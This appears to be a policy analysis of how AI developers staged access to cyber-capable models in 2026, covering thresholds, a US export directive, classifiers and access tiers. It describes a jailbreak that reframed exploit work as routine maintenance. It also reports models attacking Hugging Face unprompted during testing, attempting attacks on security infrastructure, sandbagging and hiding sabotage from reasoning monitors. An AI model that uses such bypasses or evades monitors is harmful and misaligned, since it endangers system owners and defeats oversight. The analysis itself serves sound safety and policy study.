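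A small group can also miss ordinary faults. Suppose a fault affects 1 organization in 100. If the developer picks 20 partners at random, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that the fault affects none of them. With 200 partners, the chance falls to 13%. But real partners aren't picked at random. Twenty large technology companies probably have more in common with each other than with a county water board, so a fault that affects only small organizations could go unnoticed for longer.

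### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating either complete operations against reasonably well-protected systems or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two alternative conditions for the Critical threshold. A model meets it if it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in real use without human help, or if, told only what to achieve, it can plan a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish. A Critical model could therefore break into some of the best-protected systems without human guidance,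 whereas a High model lets attackers do more with fewer people.

OpenAI tests a model during development and compares the results with these descriptions. If OpenAI can't rule out that the model meets one, it may treat the model as though it does, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. One reason is that OpenAI worries about the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for, which could happen on the company's test servers before any customer has access.

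Anthropic's main safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no threshold for offensive cyber capability. The policy, in force since 8 July, sets thresholds for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The nearest counterpart to High and Critical is in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to meet a legal requirement. It covers cyber offence and has a tiered system for evaluating what models can do.

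Anthropic's main policy also constrains the company less than it used to. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if it was well below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, describes an earlier commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't get adequate safeguards ready in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

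A written cyber threshold lets outsiders ask whether a company followed its own rule. The decision still isn't independent, because OpenAI writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

### Four releases compared

| Release in 2026 | First users | What the developer held back | Stated condition for going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organizations | The model, from the general public | New safeguards that block its most dangerous outputs |
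| Claude Opus 4.7, a week later | Everyone | Some cyber skill, plus prohibited and high-risk tasks | Lessons from real use of the safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | About 20 partners | The model, from everyone else | More testing and partner feedback over "the coming weeks" |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Everyone for general use, selected testers for advanced cyber work | Advanced cyber work, from everyone else | OpenAI's confidence that the safeguards had "the right calibration" |

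### Mythos Preview and the growth of Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the skills it had observed in the model. For example, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic expected them to use the model for work such as penetration testing and finding flaws in compiled binaries.

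According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the model's system card, classifiers didn't block partners' requests, because Anthropic had limited the release to trusted defenders. At this stage, safety depended heavily on which partners Anthropic chose and how well those partners protected their accounts.

Some partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this broke Anthropic's own policy on publishing risk assessments, because an accident or misuse at the launch partners could affect roughly the whole internet. The argument depends on what counts as a public release, which Anthropic hadn't defined. Excluding a private trial with a few companies seems reasonable. But the complaint identifies a real problem with staged release, since outsiders may learn about the riskiest stage only when it is over.

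On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It chose organizations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. These criteria are sensible for choosing who gets access next, but they give no information about what Anthropic learned about the risk of misuse in the first eight weeks.

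During the first stage, partners found flaws so quickly that checking, reporting and patching them became the bottleneck. Anthropic couldn't have learned this from a benchmark, and it planned to shift its support towards those tasks.

### Trying the safeguards on a weaker model

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to everyone partly to see how its new cyber safeguards would work in practice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company also experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber skills specifically, so an attacker who got past the classifiers would do less damage than with Mythos Preview. The launch was also a trial of trusted access, because security professionals could apply to the new Cyber Verification Program.

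This was a good way to look for false positives, because ordinary customers' requests to debug or patch software probably look much the same whichever model they use. It was a weaker test of resistance to attack, since a skilled criminal has little reason to spend weeks jailbreaking a model with reduced hacking skills. Anthropic expected determined attempts on Mythos-class models because those models are more useful to attackers.

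Two months later, the company reported that an outside partner had found Claude Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those on Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8. The announcement gave no figures from Opus 4.7's everyday use, such as how often its safeguards blocked honest customers, so it is hard to tell how much the trial contributed.

### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable when the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic also planned to give biology researchers access to the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards.

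The pairing saves work because much of what Anthropic learns from testing one product also applies to the other. Anthropic can also move a customer between them without training a new model.

The 9 June release made access easier for attackers in one respect. In April, a criminal who wanted Mythos-level help had to get into one of about 50 organizations. From 9 June, anyone could open an account and use the same underlying model, with only the safeguards limiting what they could do with it.

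Anthropic's case for releasing Fable rested on red-teaming. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, in over 1,000 hours. A partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. In another test, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on cyber tasks, although nobody was trying to get around them.

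The bug bounty result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000*r*). That chance is still about 5% when *r* is 0.003, so the result is compatible with an average of one jailbreak for every 330 hours or so of similar work. Users of a popular model could easily put in that much effort in a day.

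The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic released the models anyway, saying that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before attackers used them at scale. That goal is reasonable, but it makes the release depend on good monitoring as well as good classifiers. Three days after the launch, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend both models.

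Anthropic also reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for security professionals. If 2% of sessions involved security work, the safeguards could trigger in every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US government had already been discussing Mythos Preview with Anthropic when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

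Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, who could use it to:

- ask whether a model still in development counts as covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order thus puts the government in its own stage, before companies such as the Glasswing partners. The 30 days end when those partners get access, which could be months before a public release.

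An earlier draft went further, calling for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited Politico. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House then abruptly postponed signing a version nearly identical to the final order in late May.

The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order gave no specifics on safety testing, and that the Commerce Department already ran a voluntary programme to evaluate models before release. The order also directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It could therefore speed up access for some defenders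 and delay it for others.

The NSA's threshold has an advantage over OpenAI's because the company that wants to sell the model doesn't decide whether the model meets it. But the process is classified, so the public can't check whether the agency applies the threshold consistently.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 partners

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as trusted partners whose participation OpenAI had "shared with the government". The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. If so, officials could in effect veto a customer's access to a commercial product, even though the framework was supposed to be voluntary.

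The request also came five weeks before the deadline for the classified benchmark. OpenAI said it was still developing the framework with the administration, so Sol's preview was at least partly improvised. The Next Web linked OpenAI's cooperation to the suspension of Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, which had shown what the government might do to a company that released first. OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

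OpenAI rated Sol as High. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of exploits, but didn't produce a complete working exploit chain on its own. OpenAI cited the limits of such tests as a reason to release the model in phases. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, organizations with government approval could also get versions with relaxed safeguards.

OpenAI wanted the preview to test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. Twenty vetted partners could help answer the second question but hardly the first, so OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 80 years on a single A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Human testers continued during the preview. The amount of computing shows that OpenAI took the search seriously, but not how hard the remaining jailbreaks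 are to find.

The full system card followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In it, OpenAI described its safeguards as a conservative starting point that it would improve with real-world use. The card opens with the six most important things to know about the models, none of which is a finding from the preview partners. If OpenAI changed anything because of the partners' experience, it didn't feature the change prominently.

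### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI didn't find out until a week later. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training of Astra and other frontier models for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring.

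On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Meanwhile, vetted defenders got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which reached only the High threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

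By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.

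Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built one exploit chain that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file, and another that gave an ordinary user administrator privileges. These results are impressive, but the published examples cover only a few products, and the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have had other evidence or made a cautious judgement. In either case, strengthening the safeguards was better than waiting for more examples.

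OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. It used the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in that attack and gave the model opportunities to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

However, the release documents contain evidence against one of the safeguards. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its written reasoning, but found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. A model that can hide its abilities could also appear to be below a future threshold when it is not. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly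 from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of "alpha testers". The group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. In April, OpenAI was not yet offering its permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber model to US agencies, according to Axios.

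OpenAI planned to give Daybreak Blue customers access next, once it was confident that Astra could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. Under the December rules, Blue approval alone doesn't loosen Astra's safeguards.

### Did evidence or pressure set the schedule?

Astra's release schedule has the strongest claim to being based on evidence. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, well before any model came close to these capabilities, and held Astra back when test results approached the threshold. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. But the Hugging Face attack would have been a strong reason to pause even without a framework. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hurry because, according to Forlini, it regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

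The government's request largely determined Sol's first stage. OpenAI announced on the first day of the preview that it planned a general release within weeks. A bad result could still have delayed the release, but the release didn't require the partners to demonstrate anything in particular.

Anthropic's timing is the hardest to explain. On 2 June it knew of no developer, including itself, with safeguards strong enough for general access to Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it called its safeguards robust enough and released Fable. It said its priority had been to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. Broad blocking may explain the change, because Fable blocked the model's cyber skills while giving the public its other abilities. But Anthropic didn't identify a test result from that week that had changed its mind.

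Competition can be a legitimate reason to move quickly. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast was right, every month of delay shortened the defenders' head start. But a company could use the same forecast to justify almost any release date it wanted, so it should also provide evidence that its safeguards are ready.

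Some stages were based on computing capacity rather than safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable in subscription plans until 22 June, then charge extra for it until the company had enough capacity.

Both companies published a lot about their models' capabilities, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem with monitoring Astra. Outsiders could judge the stages more easily if developers announced the conditions for the next one in advance. For example, OpenAI could have promised to open Astra's advanced cyber work to more customers once wrong blocks affected fewer than 2% of the alpha testers' tasks and outside red-teamers had gone 2,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A company might later find that it had chosen a poor measure and change it, but it would have to explain the change in public.

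Anthropic could set out such conditions in its regular risk reports, which it aims to have outside experts review. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August edition, notes that the edition has no chapter or formal rating for offensive cyber capability, though that subject influenced more of the report's changes than any other.

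## What makes a developer tighten or loosen access after launch?

A developer that hosts its own model can change the limits on it at any time after launch, and Anthropic and OpenAI did this often in 2026. The changes followed complaints from customers, reports from outside researchers, pressure from the US government, or discoveries in the companies' own tests.

### What a developer can change

| Control | Example from 2026 | Who notices |
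|---|---|---|
| Classifier boundary | Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier in June | Anyone whose requests resemble the blocked task |
| Fallback model | Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 for blocked biology requests to Fable 5 | Customers with blocked requests |
| Models covered by a tier | Daybreak Blue doesn't loosen GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards | Customers who switch to a newer model |
| Eligibility | OpenAI stopped taking individual applications for Daybreak Red | New applicants |
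| Usage limits | Mythos and Fable share half of the weekly limit on some Claude plans | Heavy users |
| Full suspension | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Everyone |

These controls differ a lot in speed and precision. A developer can suspend a model within hours, but that cuts off every customer. Retraining a classifier affects only certain kinds of request, but took Anthropic about two weeks in June. In an emergency, the developer mostly has imprecise options, such as sending all coding requests to a weaker model until a better classifier is ready.

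Usage limits do the least for safety. Customers on Anthropic's Max and Ultra plans who reach the shared limit can keep using Mythos by paying for usage credits. The limit therefore makes heavy use more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and is probably meant more to manage computing capacity than to reduce misuse.

### What prompts a change

Customers complain about false positives. Three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found its safeguards too broad. Such complaints are useful but lopsided, because honest customers have reason to report being blocked, while attackers don't report getting through. A developer that listened only to its customers would probably keep loosening its safeguards until something went wrong.

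The developer can learn what its safeguards miss only by searching for misuse itself or asking outsiders to test them. When Fable 5 returned to sale, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit suspected cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

When monitoring finds misuse, the right response depends on how common it is. If one customer is responsible, the developer can narrow or end that customer's access without affecting anyone else. If many accounts use the same technique, the developer may have to change the classifier for everyone, as Anthropic did after studying its 832 banned accounts.

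Rival models change how much harm an answer adds. The developer in the earlier example blocks any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If competitors release models that would give an attacker most of the same help, answering might add only a tenth as much damage. The threshold would then rise to about 9%, and the developer should allow many requests it used to block.

Developers have financial reasons both to loosen and to tighten access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe. Wrongly blocking legitimate requests makes it harder to show growth, and a publicized jailbreak makes the safety assurances less credible.

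### How a jailbreak report took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government hadn't objected, according to a source close to Anthropic quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

That week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, stress-tested the model. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, they used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable refused when the request was plainly about security but helped when they presented the work as routine maintenance. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

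*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but also stressed that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

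Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* gives a different origin, citing a Politico report that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

The accounts also conflict on how much warning Anthropic got. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that the government gave it a 90-minute deadline and had not previously said it considered Fable a national security threat. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls on Friday 12 June and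 argued that the officials had misunderstood a narrow problem.

The export control directive arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running.

Identity checks could make a future suspension narrower. Anthropic now checks a government ID for each individual in the Cyber Verification Program, so it might be able to let some of them keep access under a similar order. But most users of a public model have never shown ID, and checking the owner of a company account doesn't establish the nationality of every employee.

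### Was the bypass serious enough?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't justify recalling a commercial product. Anthropic said that applying that standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also said that weaker models could do the same tasks, and its later tests confirmed this.

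Officials considered Anthropic uncooperative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relayed White House adviser David Sacks's account that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a senior official's view that the company's conduct had damaged the government's trust.

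According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials also accused Anthropic of ignoring an executive order signed a week before the launch, because it hadn't waited for the government to set up a clearinghouse that could have approved the release. The order's framework was voluntary, so Anthropic broke no rule. But this complaint may explain why officials were unwilling to accept its claim that the bypass was minor.

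Financial Express, citing Semafor, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same bypass. This allegation is more serious, but no public evidence supports it. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised it with the company, and that the company blocks access from inside China. If the suspicion was correct, it would have justified a much faster response than Amazon's report alone did.

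The government also had a reasonable technical concern. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from Mythos-level skills, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. A bypass that exposed only simple flaws might have been a first step towards one that exposed much more. The comparison with weaker models doesn't fully address this concern, because those models don't have Mythos-level skills.

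Anthropic replied that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Most outside evidence also favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the paper at Anthropic's request and found ordinary defensive work in it. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although Moussouris noted that colleagues who shared this view hadn't yet read the paper. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Amazon's tests had found the same behaviour in every frontier model the company tried, including its own. That would fit Jassy's broader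 concern and support worrying about the whole industry, but it would be a poor reason to single out Fable.

On the public evidence, suspending the model for everyone was out of proportion to what the researchers had found. A short pause on coding requests would have dealt with the immediate risk without affecting Fable's other users.

### The new classifier and the return

The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases Fable may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

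An attacker could try to get around a block that works 99% of the time by repeating the request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. By then the account would have a long string of blocked requests on record, which monitoring should detect.

The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic didn't say by how much. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defence. That was too pessimistic about the fix, since the classifier does block the technique, but at least partly right about the harm to defence. By Anthropic's own account, the change denied attackers nothing they couldn't get from older models, so it added little security while hindering customers who wanted help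 with their own code. The change makes more sense as a way to get the model back on sale.

The return also came with conditions. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the right to bring back a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Lutnick saying officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds much like licensing.

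Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes, which should make the government less likely to first hear of a problem from one of Anthropic's investors.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

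The dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has been drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

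- capability gain, another name for uplift
- breadth, or how many kinds of target and attack it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to produce a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem or if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is easy to use and widely known.

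The severity level is supposed to determine the size of the response. If attackers were using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic would start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. Based on its evidence, the Amazon report would score at or near zero for capability gain, so it would probably call for a routine fix and certainly not a suspension. Anthropic's announcement of the scale described a specific response only for the most severe class, so it is unclear what a developer should do about a medium or high score.

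A jailbreak's score also depends on who assigns it. A developer has a reason to score its own model's jailbreaks low, and the rule against lowering a level doesn't help if the first score was too low. In June, Anthropic said on the day of the directive that other public models could do the same things, and the government acted anyway. A quick score from a tester both sides trusted would have helped more than a better formula.

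### Loosening by retraining

Retraining can also make a classifier less restrictive. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

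To do this, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for what to block and allow. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Fable can now help much more with questions about symptoms or lab results, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

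A developer can reduce false blocks either by raising the threshold for blocking or by improving the classifier. Raising the threshold also lets more harmful requests through. A better classifier can avoid this trade-off, and Anthropic mostly relied on one to reduce false blocks in biology. It said it had checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed.

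A developer can loosen access to cybersecurity capabilities only so far by improving its classifier, because a hospital's penetration tester and a criminal can send identical requests. In biology, a question about a blood test differs from one about making a virus more dangerous, so a classifier can learn to separate them. Once a developer has fixed the easy mistakes in cybersecurity, it has to use identity checks and access tiers to loosen access further.

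### How Daybreak Blue changed from model to model

OpenAI has tightened its defensive tier, Daybreak Blue, by setting stricter rules for newer models. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol for any user who has it. On GPT-6.1 Sol, it does so only if the user's organization also has Red approval, and it does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra.

A malware analyst with Blue access at a small company that doesn't have Red would lose the more permissive safeguards by switching from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, even though the analyst's job and approval haven't changed. An analyst at a company with Red could make the same switch and see no change until GPT-6.2.

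OpenAI doesn't explain the differences on its help page. The most likely reason is that newer models are better at hacking. GPT-6 Astra, for example, met OpenAI's Critical threshold. Uplift could also explain the pattern, since an older model adds less to what attackers can get elsewhere. OpenAI may also have learned something it hasn't published from how Blue customers used the earlier models.

This way of tightening is much less disruptive than a suspension because nobody's existing work stops overnight, but its effect builds up slowly. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older model for approved customers, from its API on 1 February 2027 and advises those customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. If OpenAI retires GPT-6 Sol and the other models that Blue covers without relaxing the rules for newer ones, Blue approval alone will eventually not give access to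 any model.

### The Cyber Verification Program since October

Anthropic loosened its programme in the two months after introducing the three tiers. In October, it took only expressions of interest for constrained products, such as code scanners whose users can't direct the model. By early December, it was accepting applications for defensive products of this kind under Defense Access.

Anthropic hasn't said why it opened this category. One possible reason is its experience with its Claude Security product, which has worked in much the same way since August.

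Reviews of defensive applicants also seem to have become faster. In October Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. It now aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days, though its target for Red Team Access has lengthened to two weeks.

The rules on sign-in and API keys for Defense Access will get stricter on 15 December, as the tier reaches more people through more products. This combination is sensible because wider access gives thieves more accounts to target. A developer can loosen access by admitting more customers while also tightening it by asking more of each one.

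### New limits on cryptography

The developers' own discoveries led to the most recent tightening. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

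The companies said the weaknesses don't pose an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and won't publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Publishing these attacks helped other researchers at little risk because neither affected any system in use, whereas the December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on now.

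Weaknesses in cryptographic methods are harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. A software maker can often patch a bug in days, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, which they consider an aggressive schedule. A hospital that puts off ordinary patches will probably take much longer. Attackers could therefore exploit a published weakness for years, which is a strong reason to withhold the details and restrict access to the models.

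The companies haven't specified which tasks they will block, or whether approved customers will get exceptions. In July, Anthropic classed research testing of cryptographic protocols such as TLS as low-risk dual use, and it may now need to narrow that category. But the companies are also urging everyone to move to new cryptography quickly. Engineers doing that work will ask models which of their systems use the old methods, how those methods can fail and whether the replacements are sound. A classifier that reacts to any mention of breaking encryption would hinder these engineers.

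The government may have wanted more than safeguards. According to a New York Times report cited by AFP in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing it, and argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Similarly, the new safeguards can't restrain anyone who uses another developer's model. They can still allow more time for the migration, but only until a model without such safeguards can find the same weaknesses.

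## Do the gates slow attackers, and what do they cost defenders?

Developers use access tiers to give defenders time to fix flaws before criminals have equally good models. This works only if the gates delay attackers long enough and defenders finish the repairs.

### The argument for giving defenders access first

In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the strategy as "differential access", which aims to shape who gets advanced AI hacking capabilities so that defenders have an advantage over attackers. IAPS would promote lower-risk capabilities as widely as possible and control the distribution of medium-risk ones, giving certain defenders priority.

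One scheme in *Asymmetry by Design* closely resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI later built. Classifiers block most users' requests for outputs such as proof-of-concept exploits, but authorized researchers can unlock them. According to the paper, this requires accurate classifiers that resist jailbreaks and a system to identify trusted researchers and monitor what they do. The scheme was meant to be open to many users, including academics and bug-bounty hackers. Today's offensive tiers are narrower because individuals can't apply for them.

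*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more general scheme, in which the model would refuse grey-zone requests by default and users would unlock each category of knowledge by passing a check suited to its risk. In the paper's example, pathogen biology, an ID check might unlock gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate might unlock work on viral surface proteins. Wybitul argues that this would reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals, because the developer could refuse more unverified users and fewer professionals.

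Credential checks don't fully solve the problem of deciding who should have access to offensive-security capabilities. A developer can learn quite a lot from a biosafety certificate about whether someone should be handling viruses, but a penetration tester's certificate doesn't show that the target, such as a hospital, agreed to the test.

The long-term hope is that defenders stay ahead even after attackers gain similar capabilities. Anthropic wrote in June that success could mean "a permanent advantage for defenders". This is conceivable because software makers can use the same models to check new code before release. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that attackers will soon have models that find unknown flaws. It therefore urges every organization to start finding and patching its own flaws now.

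R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that finding and patching bugs is more effective than tiering access. The two work together, since tiering is meant to delay attackers so that people have time to patch. But a developer that worked hard on its gates and neglected patching would waste that time.

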